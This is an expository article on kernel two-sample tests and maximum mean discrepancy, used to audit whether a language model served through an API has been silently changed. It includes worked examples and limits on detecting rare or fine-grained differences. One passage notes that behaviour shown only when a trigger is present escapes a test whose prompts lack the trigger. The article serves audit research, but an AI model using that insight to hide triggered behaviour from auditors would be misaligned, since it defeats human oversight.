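# Kernel two-sample tests and rare, high-frequency differences between AI models

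## What does a kernel two-sample test do when it compares two AI models?

A two-sample test is a statistical method for deciding from samples whether two probability distributions differ. A kernel two-sample test does this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. It therefore works on any data with a sensible similarity measure, including numbers, images, graphs and text. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gave the method its standard form and tested it on gene-expression data, neural recordings and the matching of database fields.

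The same framework applies to language models. A model that samples its answers returns different completions to the same prompt, so its behaviour on that prompt is a probability distribution over texts. Two models behave alike on the prompt when their distributions are equal. Many users reach a model only through a company's API, and the company can compress the model's weights, add a statistical watermark to its text or train it further without announcing the change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treated detecting such changes as a two-sample problem.

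### The problem and its two errors

The tester compares a candidate model with a reference model. The candidate may be a different model or the same model at a later date. For each model, the tester draws n prompts from the same chosen distribution π, collects one completion per prompt, and keeps the n pairs of prompt and completion. The candidate's pairs have distribution P, and the reference model's pairs have distribution Q. The hypothesis under test is P = Q. Because both models receive prompts from π, P = Q means that they have the same distribution of completions on every prompt π can produce, but not necessarily on other prompts.

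There are too many possible prompt-completion pairs to compare two models by counting how often each pair occurs. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (the words and word pieces from which a model builds text), so 25 prompts with completions of up to 50 tokens allow more than 10^256 different pairs. A usable test therefore has to treat some outputs as similar to others.

A test can raise a false alarm, rejecting P = Q when the models are the same, or it can miss a difference that exists. The tester caps the false-alarm rate in advance at a chosen level, α, often 0.05. Power is the probability of detecting a given difference, and the tester can't fix it in advance without assuming something about that difference.

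Gretton and colleagues give an argument for that last point that also applies to models. Suppose a candidate model only replays outputs picked at random from a stored set of 10,000 that the reference model once produced, and a tester draws 100 outputs from it. About six times in ten, no stored output comes up twice, and the 100 outputs are then a genuine sample from the reference model. In those cases no test can tell the two models apart, although their distributions may be very different.

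Many auditors instead run both models through a benchmark and compare the scores, but a score records only whether each output was right. Gao and colleagues point out that users often sample long texts, while these audits tend to use short answers and take the most probable token at every step, which checks the peak of each distribution but not its spread. In one of their comparisons on coding problems, two versions of a model both scored below 10 per cent, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish. Matching summary figures can hide differences in simpler settings too. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) plots three distributions that have the same mean and the same variance along each axis but clearly different shapes. A drawback of comparing whole distributions is that a harmless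 change of wording counts as a difference just as a harmful one does, so a rejection is evidence that something changed but not that it got worse.

### From a similarity score to a distance

A function k(x, y) is a kernel if it equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some feature map φ, a rule that turns each item into a list of numbers (possibly an infinite list). The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. For points in space, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar.

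For text, Gao and colleagues mainly use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. Its feature map has one entry for every combination of position and token, equal to 1 if the completion has that token in that position and 0 otherwise.

The mean embedding of a distribution is the average of its feature lists, μ_P = E φ(X), where X is a random draw from P. Under the Hamming kernel it is the table of how often each token occurs in each position. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the two mean embeddings, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Squaring it and multiplying out gives a formula that needs only the kernel and never the features themselves:

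MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity between two candidate outputs to the average similarity between two reference outputs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a candidate output and a reference output. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. A kernel is called characteristic if a result of zero also implies P = Q, but the Hamming kernel is not characteristic.

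The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under P and its mean under Q, among all functions of the outputs that the kernel's features can express with size at most 1. The function that gives this largest difference, called the witness function, is proportional to E k(X, t) − E k(Y, t), so it is high at outputs t that resemble the candidate's more than the reference model's.

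Gretton and colleagues use "the MMD" to mean the distance, while Gao and colleagues use it to mean the square of the distance, so a value of 0.03 means something quite different in the two conventions.

The kernel also has to account for prompts. Gao and colleagues multiply the similarity of two completions by 1 if they answer the same prompt and by 0 if they do not. Under this definition, the squared MMD is the sum of the squared MMDs on each prompt, each weighted by the square of that prompt's probability, because both completions in a pair must answer the same prompt. Gao and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the average over prompts. With 25 equally likely prompts, it is one twenty-fifth of that average. The test still works, but its result can't be read as a typical distance per prompt.

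### A computation by hand

In practice the tester has samples x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ and replaces each expectation by an average over pairs. The usual estimator is

(1/(n(n−1))) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(n(n−1))) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums run over pairs with i ≠ j and the last one over all pairs. Leaving out the comparison of an output with itself makes the estimator unbiased: averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, it equals the true squared MMD.

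Take a single prompt, "Will it rain?", and suppose each model gives four answers of two words.

- Candidate: "yes today", "yes today", "yes tonight", "no today".
- Reference: "no tonight", "no tonight", "no today", "yes tonight".

Under the Hamming kernel, two identical answers score 2, two that share one word score 1, and two that share no words score 0. The candidate's four answers form six pairs. The two copies of "yes today" score 2 with each other, and each copy scores 1 with "yes tonight" and 1 with "no today". The remaining pair scores 0. The total is 6, so the average is 1. The reference model's answers have the same pattern, so their average is also 1. The 16 pairs that take one answer from each model have a total score of 12, an average of 0.75. The estimate of the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5.

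We can check the estimate by computing the squared distance directly from the feature frequencies. In the candidate's sample, "yes" has frequency 3/4, "no" 1/4, "today" 3/4 and "tonight" 1/4. In the reference sample, the frequencies are swapped within each pair. Each of the four entries differs by 1/2, so the squared distance between the two lists is 4 × 1/4 = 1. This is twice the unbiased estimate because it includes self-comparisons, which inflate the apparent similarity within each sample. The unbiased estimator leaves these out, so it can be negative even though a squared distance cannot.

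### The permutation test

The tester can't tell from the estimate alone whether 0.5 is large, because two samples from the same model would also differ by chance. The tester needs a threshold that the estimate would exceed at most a fraction α of the time if both samples came from the same model.

The theory of the estimator does not give a convenient threshold. When P = Q, the distribution of n times the estimate converges, as n grows, to that of a weighted sum of squared normal variables, shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown common distribution. Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution, but these are very conservative. In the two-word example at level 0.05, the better of them could not reject P = Q with fewer than twelve answers per model, even if the two models never used the same word in the same position.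 Most testers therefore set the threshold by permutation (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*).

1. Compute the estimate on the two real samples.
2. Pool all 2n pairs, keeping every completion attached to its prompt.
3. Shuffle the pool, deal n pairs into one pile and n into the other, and compute the estimate for these two piles.
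4. Repeat the shuffle B times, for instance 999.
5. Count the shuffled estimates that are at least as large as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Reject P = Q if it is no greater than α.

If the models are the same, the labels "candidate" and "reference" are arbitrary, and the real arrangement is just one more shuffle, no more likely than any other to rank among the top 5 per cent. The false-alarm rate is therefore the same at any sample size and with any kernel, though a poor kernel reduces the test's power to detect real differences.

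The "+ 1" counts the real arrangement among the shuffles. The permutation algorithm in Gao and colleagues omits it and reports b/B, which can be exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives the corrected formula, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the assumptions and proofs for it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) has a theorem on the validity of tests with random permutations. With 999 shuffles, the correction is tiny. With only 20, a test at level 0.05 that omits it rejects even when one shuffled estimate is at least as large as the real one, so its false-alarm rate can reach 2 in 21, or almost 10 per cent.

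Eight answers are few enough to go through every possible split. There are 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four:

| Estimate of squared MMD | Number of splits |
|---|---|
| 1.67 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 16 |
| −0.08 | 32 |
| −0.67 | 18 |

The real split is one of the 16 at 0.50. Twenty of the 70 splits have a value of 0.50 or more, so the p-value is 20/70, or 0.29, and the tester has no grounds for rejecting equality. The sample was too small for any split to justify rejection, since even the most lopsided split of these eight answers has a p-value of 4/70, just above the 0.05 threshold.

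A tester who can draw freely from the reference model can also take both samples from it many times and see how large the estimate gets. Gao and colleagues mostly did this. When they compared each of eight language models with itself at level 0.05, they measured false-alarm rates between 0.04 and 0.07.

### Why noise sets the limit

The test controls its rate of false alarms. Its power depends on how large the true squared MMD is relative to the scatter of its estimate, and a simple formula gives that scatter.

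Start from the case P = Q and define the centred kernel

kc(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − E k(x, X) − E k(X, x′) + E k(X, X′)

which is the similarity of two items after subtracting the mean embedding from both. Replacing k by kc does not change the estimate, because the subtracted terms cancel. Now pair up the samples and consider, for two indices i and j, the combination h = kc(xᵢ, xⱼ) + kc(yᵢ, yⱼ) − kc(xᵢ, yⱼ) − kc(xⱼ, yᵢ). Averaging h over all pairs of indices gives the estimate, apart from a negligible difference in the cross terms. Gretton and colleagues show that the variance of this average is 2E[h²]/(n(n−1)). The four terms of h are uncorrelated and each has variance E[kc²], so E[h²] = 4E[kc²]. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore, for all but the smallest samples,

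√(8 E[kc²]) / n

The denominator contains n rather than √n because the test estimates a squared distance. Each mean embedding has an error of order 1/√n, like an ordinary average, so when the true distance is zero, the error in the squared distance is of order 1/n.

If the models differ, the variance has an additional term, which Wei and colleagues write out exactly. It is proportional to 1/n and to the squared size of the difference. When the squared MMD is far below 1/n (strictly, √(8 E[kc²])/n), this term is negligible compared with the existing noise. The estimate is then distributed almost as if the models were identical, and the test rejects only slightly more often than its false-alarm rate. Doubling the kernel doubles both the signal and the noise, so it doesn't make the test more sensitive.

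In the rain example, if the reference model gives each of the four possible answers equally often, E[kc²] is 1/2 and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 2/n. With n = 4 that is 0.5, the same size as the earlier, unconvincing estimate. If the candidate begins with "yes" 51 per cent of the time instead of 50, and is otherwise identical, the squared MMD is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. With 1,000 answers per model the standard deviation is 0.002, ten times larger, and a test at level 0.05 detects the change about 6.5 per cent of the time. With 30,000 answers per model the squared MMD is three standard deviations, but the test still misses the change about 40 per cent of the time because the further variance term has become important.

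Extra samples from only one model help up to a limit. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance for samples of unequal size. By its formula, a tester with n outputs from the candidate and an unlimited supply from the reference model gets half the standard deviation of a tester with n from each. Only more outputs from the candidate will reduce the remaining half.

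The smallest MMD the test can reliably detect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs, so detecting a difference with a tenth of the MMD takes about a hundred times as many outputs. Gretton and colleagues established this rate for their test. Kim and Schrab (2023), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, proved matching upper and lower bounds, which means that no test, kernel-based or otherwise, can reliably detect every difference whose MMD is below this limit. This is a worst-case result, so a different kernel may still do better on a particular difference if the two models are further apart under that kernel, relative to the noise.

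The test can miss a real difference if it is fine-grained, meaning that P alternates between being above and below Q over distances short compared with the bandwidth. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, write the squared MMD as a weighted sum over patterns of difference. The weights shrink towards zero as the patterns get finer, so even a large fine-grained difference may contribute almost nothing. The test can also miss a rare difference. If the candidate behaves differently in only a small fraction of its outputs, the ordinary outputs dilute the change in the mean embedding. Finally, some behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. If no prompt in π contains the trigger, this behaviour creates no difference between P and Q, and a larger n does not help.

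## Why can a kernel that separates all distributions still miss a difference?

With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is zero only when P equals Q, so any difference between two models makes it positive. But *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026), a review of methods for finding when a stream of data changed its distribution, notes that a characteristic kernel "guarantees identification, not power." The MMD can be positive but small, and a test with a finite sample needs it to be large enough to stand out from the noise.

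### The MMD as a comparison of waves

The gap between the two is easiest to see when the outputs are numbers, or lists of numbers such as the coordinates that an embedding model assigns to a text. Many common kernels then depend only on the difference between two outputs, so that k(x, y) = ψ(x − y) for some function ψ. These are the translation-invariant kernels, and the Gaussian kernel is one of them. By a theorem of Bochner, a continuous function ψ gives a valid kernel exactly when it is a mixture of waves with non-negative weights:

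ψ(x − y) = ∫ e^(−iω(x − y)) dΛ(ω)

Here ω is a frequency, e^(iωx) is shorthand for the pair of waves cos ωx and sin ωx, and Λ, the kernel's spectrum, gives the weight of each frequency. The weights add up to ψ(0), which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

The average of these waves over a model's outputs, φ_P(ω) = E e^(iωX), is the characteristic function of P. ("Characteristic" has a different meaning in "characteristic kernel".) The function's values at all frequencies together determine P completely.

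Now put the mixture of waves into the formula for the squared MMD. Because X and X′ are independent, the average of e^(−iω(X − X′)) splits into a product of two averages, so E k(X, X′) is the integral of |φ_P(ω)|² against the spectrum. The second term gives |φ_Q(ω)|² in the same way, and the third supplies the cross terms. Together they make a perfect square:

MMD²(P, Q) = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω)

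*Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009), the main source for the theory of characteristic kernels, gives this formula. When ψ(0) = 1, the squared MMD is the average squared gap between the two models at a frequency drawn at random from the spectrum. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, this frequency is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. A difference between the models at frequencies near 10/σ is therefore about ten standard deviations from the mean and contributes almost nothing to the squared MMD.

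Sriperumbudur and colleagues also describe the MMD without using frequencies. Up to a constant, it is the square root of the integrated squared difference between the two densities after both have been blurred by the same random noise. For the Gaussian kernel, this noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√2. Blurring never makes two different densities identical, but it flattens fine ripples far more than broad slopes.

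### Which kernels are characteristic

By the Fourier formula, a bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel is characteristic if and only if its spectrum has full support, meaning that every interval of frequencies, however short, has some weight.

The squared gap |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² is a continuous function of ω, so if it is positive at one frequency, it is positive on a small interval around it. With full support, that interval has positive weight, so the integral is positive. Therefore, if the MMD is zero, the two characteristic functions agree everywhere, and P equals Q.

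Conversely, suppose the kernel's spectrum skips an interval of frequencies. We can add to a reference density a small ripple made only of frequencies in that gap. The ripple integrates to zero, so the total probability is still 1, and if the reference density has heavy enough tails and the ripple is small enough, the sum is never negative. The result is a probability density that differs from the reference only at frequencies to which the kernel gives no weight, so the MMD between the two is exactly zero.

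| Kernel | ψ(x) | Spectrum at ω, up to a constant | Characteristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−x²/2σ²) | exp(−σ²ω²/2) | Yes |
| Laplacian | exp(−∣x∣/σ) | 1/(1 + σ²ω²) | Yes |
| Triangle | 1 − ∣x∣ up to distance 1, then 0 | sin²(ω/2)/ω² | Yes |
| Sinc | sin(cx)/x | 1 up to frequency c, then 0 | No |

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are both characteristic, but the Gaussian's spectrum falls much faster. At ω = 10/σ, the Laplacian's weight is about a hundredth of its weight at zero, while the Gaussian's is less than 10⁻²¹ of its weight at zero. The triangle kernel has no weight at frequencies 2π, 4π, 6π and so on, but it is still characteristic because these points are isolated and every interval around them carries weight.

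The sinc kernel fails because it gives no weight to frequencies above c. Sriperumbudur and colleagues carry out the construction above for this kernel by adding a ripple to a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. The sinc kernel does separate distributions confined to a bounded region, under mild conditions. The characteristic function of such a distribution is so smooth that its values on any one interval determine its values everywhere, so two of these distributions that differ at high frequencies must also differ at some low ones. In principle, the low frequencies are therefore enough to detect any ripple, but a tester would have to measure them with impractically high precision.

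Polynomial kernels are not translation-invariant, so the spectrum theorem doesn't cover them, but their MMD can be calculated directly. With k(x, y) = (1 + xy)², the squared MMD is twice the squared difference of the two means plus the squared difference of the two averages of x². It is zero whenever the means and variances agree. For example, this kernel gives an MMD of zero between a fair coin that gives +1 or −1 and a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1.

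Raw texts can't be subtracted from one another, so frequencies in this form aren't defined for them, but a more general sufficient condition applies. Sriperumbudur and colleagues call a kernel k integrally strictly positive definite if ∬ k(x, y) dμ(x) dμ(y) is positive for every non-zero way μ of spreading positive and negative weight over the outputs. The squared MMD is this integral with μ = P − Q, so such a kernel is characteristic on any space. If the set of possible outputs is finite, as it is for texts of bounded length, the condition holds exactly when the table of similarities between all possible outputs has no zero eigenvalue.

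A kernel test can only detect differences that are present in the data it uses. Song proves that if a fixed processing step maps two distributions to the same distribution of results, no test computed from those results has power above its level. For example, a tester who keeps only the first 50 tokens of each completion can't detect a change that begins at the 51st, even with a characteristic kernel on 50-token texts.

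### How small the distance can get

To show how little the guarantee promises, Sriperumbudur and colleagues took a reference density q, symmetric about zero, and gave the candidate the density

p(x) = q(x)(1 + α sin(νπx))

The candidate has the reference's overall shape with a ripple on top, where α sets the ripple's height and ν its frequency. The experiment used two choices of q, a uniform distribution on [−1, 1] and a normal distribution with variance 2. The result at each value of ν is the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD from 1,000 outputs per model, averaged over 100 repeats. The triangle kernel and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²) are both characteristic, but with each of them the estimate fell towards zero as ν grew.

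For the normal reference and the Gaussian kernel, the Fourier formula gives a squared MMD of exactly (α²/6)(e^(−2ν²π²/9) − e^(−2ν²π²)). With α = 1/2, this is 0.0046 at ν = 1 and 0.0000065 at ν = 2, although the ripple has the same height in both cases and only its spacing halves. The noise formula gives the estimator a standard deviation of about 0.0009 with 1,000 outputs per model. The difference at ν = 1 is therefore five standard deviations and easy to detect. At ν = 2 it is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the tester would need about 430,000 outputs from each model to raise it to three.

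With the triangle kernel, the estimate had troughs on top of the general decline, at the values of ν where the kernel's spectrum is zero (ν = 2, 4, 6 and so on). Using this kernel amounts to averaging each density over a sliding window of width 1 and comparing the results. A ripple with ν = 2 has period 1, so every window contains exactly one full cycle and the ups and downs nearly cancel. They don't cancel completely because the height of q changes a little across the window. The theory guarantees that the MMD stays above zero, but when q is a Gaussian, widening it can bring the MMD at the troughs arbitrarily close to zero.

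This also happens on spaces without waves. The patterns in the weighted sum of Hagrass and Sriperumbudur are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and the weight of the l-th pattern is its eigenvalue λ_l. Sriperumbudur and colleagues add a fixed amount τ of the l-th pattern to a reference density, together with a small constant that keeps the total probability at 1. They assume a compact space (on the line, a closed and bounded set), bounded eigenfunctions and eigenvalues that fall fast enough. The two models then differ by about τ in their average value of the l-th pattern, however large l is. But the squared MMD is close to τ²λ_l, which goes to zero as l grows.

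This happens because the MMD is the largest difference in means over functions whose size, in the kernel's norm, is at most 1. The l-th pattern has a difference in means of τ, which would expose the change, but its size is 1/√λ_l. Scaling it down to size 1 reduces the difference to τ√λ_l.

The eigenvalues of a bounded kernel must shrink toward zero, however the kernel is designed. They add up to an average of k(x, x), which is finite, and an infinite list of positive numbers with a finite total must tend to zero. *On the Optimality of Kernel-Embedding Based Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2017) compares the squared MMD with the chi-squared distance, which adds up the same squared differences with every weight equal to 1. Since the MMD's weights are the shrinking eigenvalues, the squared MMD can be far smaller than the chi-squared distance.

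### A worked example on a 24-hour clock

Suppose two models each answer a question with a time of day, represented as an angle x from 0 to 2π on a 24-hour circle. The reference model is equally likely to name any time, so its density is 1/(2π). The candidate has density (1 + sin(mx))/(2π) for some positive whole number m. With m = 1, it names times between midnight and noon more often. With m = 12, it more often names times in the first hour of every two-hour block, such as midnight to one and two to three.

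For every m, the candidate puts 82 per cent of its answers in its preferred periods, and the reference puts 50 per cent there. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of outputs. Here it is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every m, so by this measure all the candidates differ equally from the reference.

A translation-invariant kernel on a circle is a sum over whole-number frequencies, ψ(x − y) = Σ A(j) e^(ij(x − y)), where A(j) is the weight of frequency j. The kernel is characteristic exactly when A(j) is positive for every j other than zero. The densities of the two models differ only at frequencies m and −m, with a gap of size 1/2 at each, so the squared MMD is A(m)/4 + A(−m)/4 = A(m)/2.

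A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, wrapped around the circle, has A(j) = (σ/√2π) e^(−σ²j²/2). By the noise formula, the standard deviation of the estimate would be 4√(A(1)² + A(2)² + …)/n if both models were the reference. This is 0.90/n for σ = 0.5 (just under two hours on the clock) and 0.46/n for σ = 0.1 (23 minutes). The table gives the number of outputs from each model at which the squared MMD equals three of these standard deviations.

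| m | Length of each preferred period | Squared MMD, σ = 0.5 | Outputs needed, σ = 0.5 | Outputs needed, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 0.088 | 31 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 hours | 0.013 | 200 | 75 |
| 8 | 90 minutes | 0.000033 | 81,000 | 96 |
| 12 | 1 hour | 0.0000000015 | 1.8 billion | 143 |

At the two largest counts, a test at level 0.05 detects the difference about nine times in ten. The small counts are somewhat too low, because the extra variance that appears when the models differ is not negligible with so few outputs.

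The kernel with σ = 0.5 is characteristic, but at m = 12 the test needs 1.8 billion answers from each model to detect that the candidate puts 82 per cent of them in alternate hours. A tester who knew m could compare the share of each model's answers that fall in the preferred periods, and the difference would reach three standard deviations with about 45 answers per model for every m in the table. The kernel test needs far more because the kernel's weights are spread over many patterns in advance, and this pattern's weight is only three billionths. A narrower kernel does much better at m = 12 but needs more than twice as many outputs at m = 1, so choosing a bandwidth means trading sensitivity to some frequencies for sensitivity to others.

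### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

The clock example has a large total variation distance and a tiny MMD, so a small MMD doesn't prove that two models are close in total variation. A large MMD does prove that they are far apart, because the MMD is at most 2√C times the total variation distance, where C is the largest value of k(x, x). Sriperumbudur and colleagues omit the factor 2 because they define total variation as twice the usual quantity.

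The Wasserstein distance measures something else: the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q. If the distance between two outputs is the distance between their kernel features, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that

MMD ≤ Wasserstein ≤ √(MMD² + 4C)

The right-hand side is never less than 2√C, and no two outputs are more than 2√C apart under that distance. The upper bound therefore holds for any two models, so it gives no guarantee in the other direction.

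On the clock, the Wasserstein distance between candidate and reference is about 2.4/m hours. It also shrinks as the ripple gets finer, because probability has to move only as far as the neighbouring period. But from m = 1 to m = 12 it falls by a factor of 12, while the MMD with σ = 0.5 falls by a factor of about 7,600.

The two distances also respond differently to distant outputs. Suppose the reference always answers 0, while the candidate answers 1/ε in a fraction ε of cases and 0 otherwise. The Wasserstein distance is then 1 for every ε, because the rarer answers are also further away. A Gaussian kernel treats all distant answers as equally dissimilar, so the MMD is about ε√2 and goes to 0 as ε does. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use this example to show that the MMD is weaker than both the Wasserstein and total variation distances. The example shows this for Wasserstein but not for total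 variation, because they give the total variation distance as 1 when it is actually ε, or 2ε in their convention.

*Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) proves that on a compact space such as the circle, the MMD of a continuous characteristic kernel goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge weakly. A sequence of distributions converges weakly to Q if the average of every bounded continuous function under the sequence approaches its average under Q. The clock candidates do this as m grows, because a fine enough ripple averages out for any continuous function of the time of day. Their MMD from Q therefore goes to zero under every continuous characteristic kernel on the circle, at a speed that depends on the kernel, while their total variation distance from Q stays at 0.32.

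On an unbounded space, even this much can fail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, correcting an earlier claim by two of them, show that the MMD of a characteristic kernel can go to zero along a sequence of distributions that doesn't converge at all. A simple example is a Gaussian kernel multiplied by g(x)g(y), where g is zero at x = 0, positive elsewhere, and fades to zero at large distances. The product is still characteristic, but the MMD between a model that always answers 0 and one that always answers t is g(t), which shrinks toward zero as the two answers move far apart. The ordinary Gaussian and Laplacian kernels don't have this defect.

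### Enough samples for each difference, but not for all of them

A test is consistent against a difference if its power tends to 1 as the sample size n grows. The MMD test with a characteristic kernel is consistent against every fixed difference, because the squared MMD is then a positive number that doesn't depend on n, while the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n and eventually falls below it. In the clock example, this happens for m = 12 and would also happen for m = 100.

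The tester would like to choose in advance a sample size large enough to detect every difference of a given total variation, but consistency doesn't guarantee that such a size exists. The clock example shows this for the wrapped Gaussian kernel, since the number of outputs needed grows without limit as m increases.

Consistency is a weak guarantee, as a result from Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues (2015) shows. In *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures*, they looked for a test that runs faster than the full MMD. An older method compares characteristic functions at a few random frequencies, but it can fail because two different characteristic functions may agree on a long interval that contains all the chosen frequencies. They instead compared the mean embeddings of P and Q at random points. For a suitably smooth characteristic kernel, such as the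 Gaussian, they proved that if the models differ, their embeddings differ at a single random point with probability 1. A test that uses only one such point is therefore consistent against every fixed difference. In the clock example, though, the difference between the embeddings at time t is A(m) sin(mt), which for m = 12 and σ = 0.5 is never larger than three billionths. Chwialkowski and colleagues note that checking more points will generally give a more powerful test.

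This limit applies to every test, not only kernel tests. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) recounts results by Le Cam (1973) and Barron (1989). They showed that no test has more than trivial power against all densities at a given total variation distance from the reference, unless the tester makes further assumptions about those densities.

The clock example shows why. Suppose the tester knows the reference exactly and knows that the candidate has density (1 + sin(mx))/2π for some whole number m from 1 to M. Someone picks m at random from that range and draws n answers from the candidate. Averaged over m, the joint density of these answers has a chi-squared distance of ((3/2)ⁿ − 1)/M from that of n reference answers. Ripples with different m are uncorrelated under the reference, so only the M pairs with equal m contribute to this distance. A test's power, averaged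 over m, can exceed its level by at most half the square root of the distance. With 45 answers and M equal to 8.4 billion, the distance is 0.01, so no test at level 0.05 has average power above 0.10, even though 45 answers are enough for a tester who knows m. The same bound holds for any larger sample if M is large enough.

To get a sample size that works for a whole class of differences, then, the tester has to exclude the finest ones by assumption, usually by assuming smoothness. If no density may have a slope steeper than L, the clock candidates with m above 2πL drop out, and a finite number remain. For a uniform reference on an interval and a cap on the slope, *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* gives the smallest total variation distance that a test can reliably detect as roughly n^(−2/5), so halving it takes between five and six times as many outputs. *On uniformly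 consistent tests* (2023) gives a more general condition. For the sets of differences it considers, a test can reliably detect everything above a threshold that shrinks to zero if and only if the set is relatively compact, meaning that every infinite sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. The ripples sin x, sin 2x, sin 3x and so on have no such subsequence, because any two of them are equally far apart. An assumption is still needed when the models are allowed to differ slightly. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025), which studies tests of whether two distributions are nearly equal, also has to assume smoothness.

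Smoothness helps much less when outputs have many coordinates. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur measure smoothness by a number s, which sets how fast the high-frequency part of the difference must fade. They measure distance by the integrated squared difference between the densities. In d dimensions, the best possible test can detect a squared distance of order n^(−4s/(4s + d)) from n outputs. With s = 1 and d = 1, halving the squared distance takes about 2.4 times as many outputs. With s = 1 and d = 100, a modest number of coordinates for a text embedding, it takes 67 million times as many.

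An MMD test with a fixed kernel doesn't achieve even these rates. *Spectral Regularized Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2023) proves a limit of this kind for the simpler problem in which the tester knows the reference distribution exactly and measures the difference by chi-squared distance. This is consistent with the earlier result of Kim and Schrab that the MMD test is the best possible up to a constant, because they measured the size of a difference by the MMD itself, which treats a fine ripple as a small difference. The test looks worse under distances that give fine and broad differences equal weight. The right measure depends on what the tester cares about, and a change in a model's behaviour can matter a great deal without being spread over low frequencies.

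In principle, language models escape the impossibility result when their outputs have bounded length. The possible texts then form a finite set, which limits how fine a difference between models can be, so some sample size is enough for all differences of a given total variation. But that sample size can be too large to be practical. For example, the kernel that equals 1 for two identical texts and 0 for any other pair is characteristic, and its squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities of each text. Suppose there are N possible texts, the reference model is equally likely to produce any text in one half of them, and the candidate is equally likely to produce any text in the other half. The two models never give the same answer, and their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, yet the squared MMD is only 4/N. Until some text comes up twice,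 the kernel is 0 for every pair of outputs and the estimate is exactly zero. To reach three standard deviations, the tester needs about 2√N outputs from each model, which is two million for a trillion possible texts.

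## What is a high-frequency difference between two bodies of text?

In the clock example, the difference between the models was a wave because times of day lie on a circle. Text is a sequence of separate tokens, so a difference between two models' texts can't be a wave in the same way. But the squared MMD is still a weighted sum over patterns of difference, which are the kernel's eigenfunctions. For many string kernels, each pattern involves a definite number of token positions, called its order, which takes the place of frequency. If one model begins its answers with "yes" more often than another, the difference has order one. If the models differ only in how often they produce certain combinations of five tokens, the difference has order five. An order-five difference counts as high-frequency because smooth string kernels give it very little weight.

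### Parities in place of waves

The calculation is simplest for a language with only two tokens, written +1 and −1, and texts of L tokens. We can measure the similarity of two texts x and y with the kernel k(x, y) = ρ^(H(x, y)), where the Hamming distance H(x, y) is the number of positions at which they differ and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.8, each differing position multiplies the similarity by 0.8.

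At a single position i, the kernel contributes a factor of 1 if the tokens match and ρ if they don't. Since xᵢyᵢ is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, this factor equals

(1 + ρ)/2 + ((1 − ρ)/2) xᵢyᵢ

The kernel is the product of L such factors. Multiplying them out gives one term for each subset S of the positions:

k(x, y) = Σ_S λ_S χ_S(x) χ_S(y), with λ_S = ((1 + ρ)/2)^(L − j) ((1 − ρ)/2)^j

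Here j is the number of positions in S, and χ_S(x) is the product of the tokens at those positions. The function χ_S is a parity: it is +1 if the chosen positions contain an even number of −1s and −1 if they contain an odd number. For the empty set it is the constant 1. Putting the sum into the formula for the squared MMD gives

MMD²(P, Q) = Σ_S λ_S (E χ_S(X) − E χ_S(Y))²

This has the same form as the Fourier formula, with parities instead of sines and cosines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes parities as the basic waves on binary strings. The kernel is characteristic because all the weights are positive and the averages of the parities together determine a distribution.

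Each token added to a parity multiplies the parity's weight by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this factor is 1/9, so a parity over five tokens has 1/59,049 of the weight of the constant function and 1/6,561 of the weight of a parity over one token.

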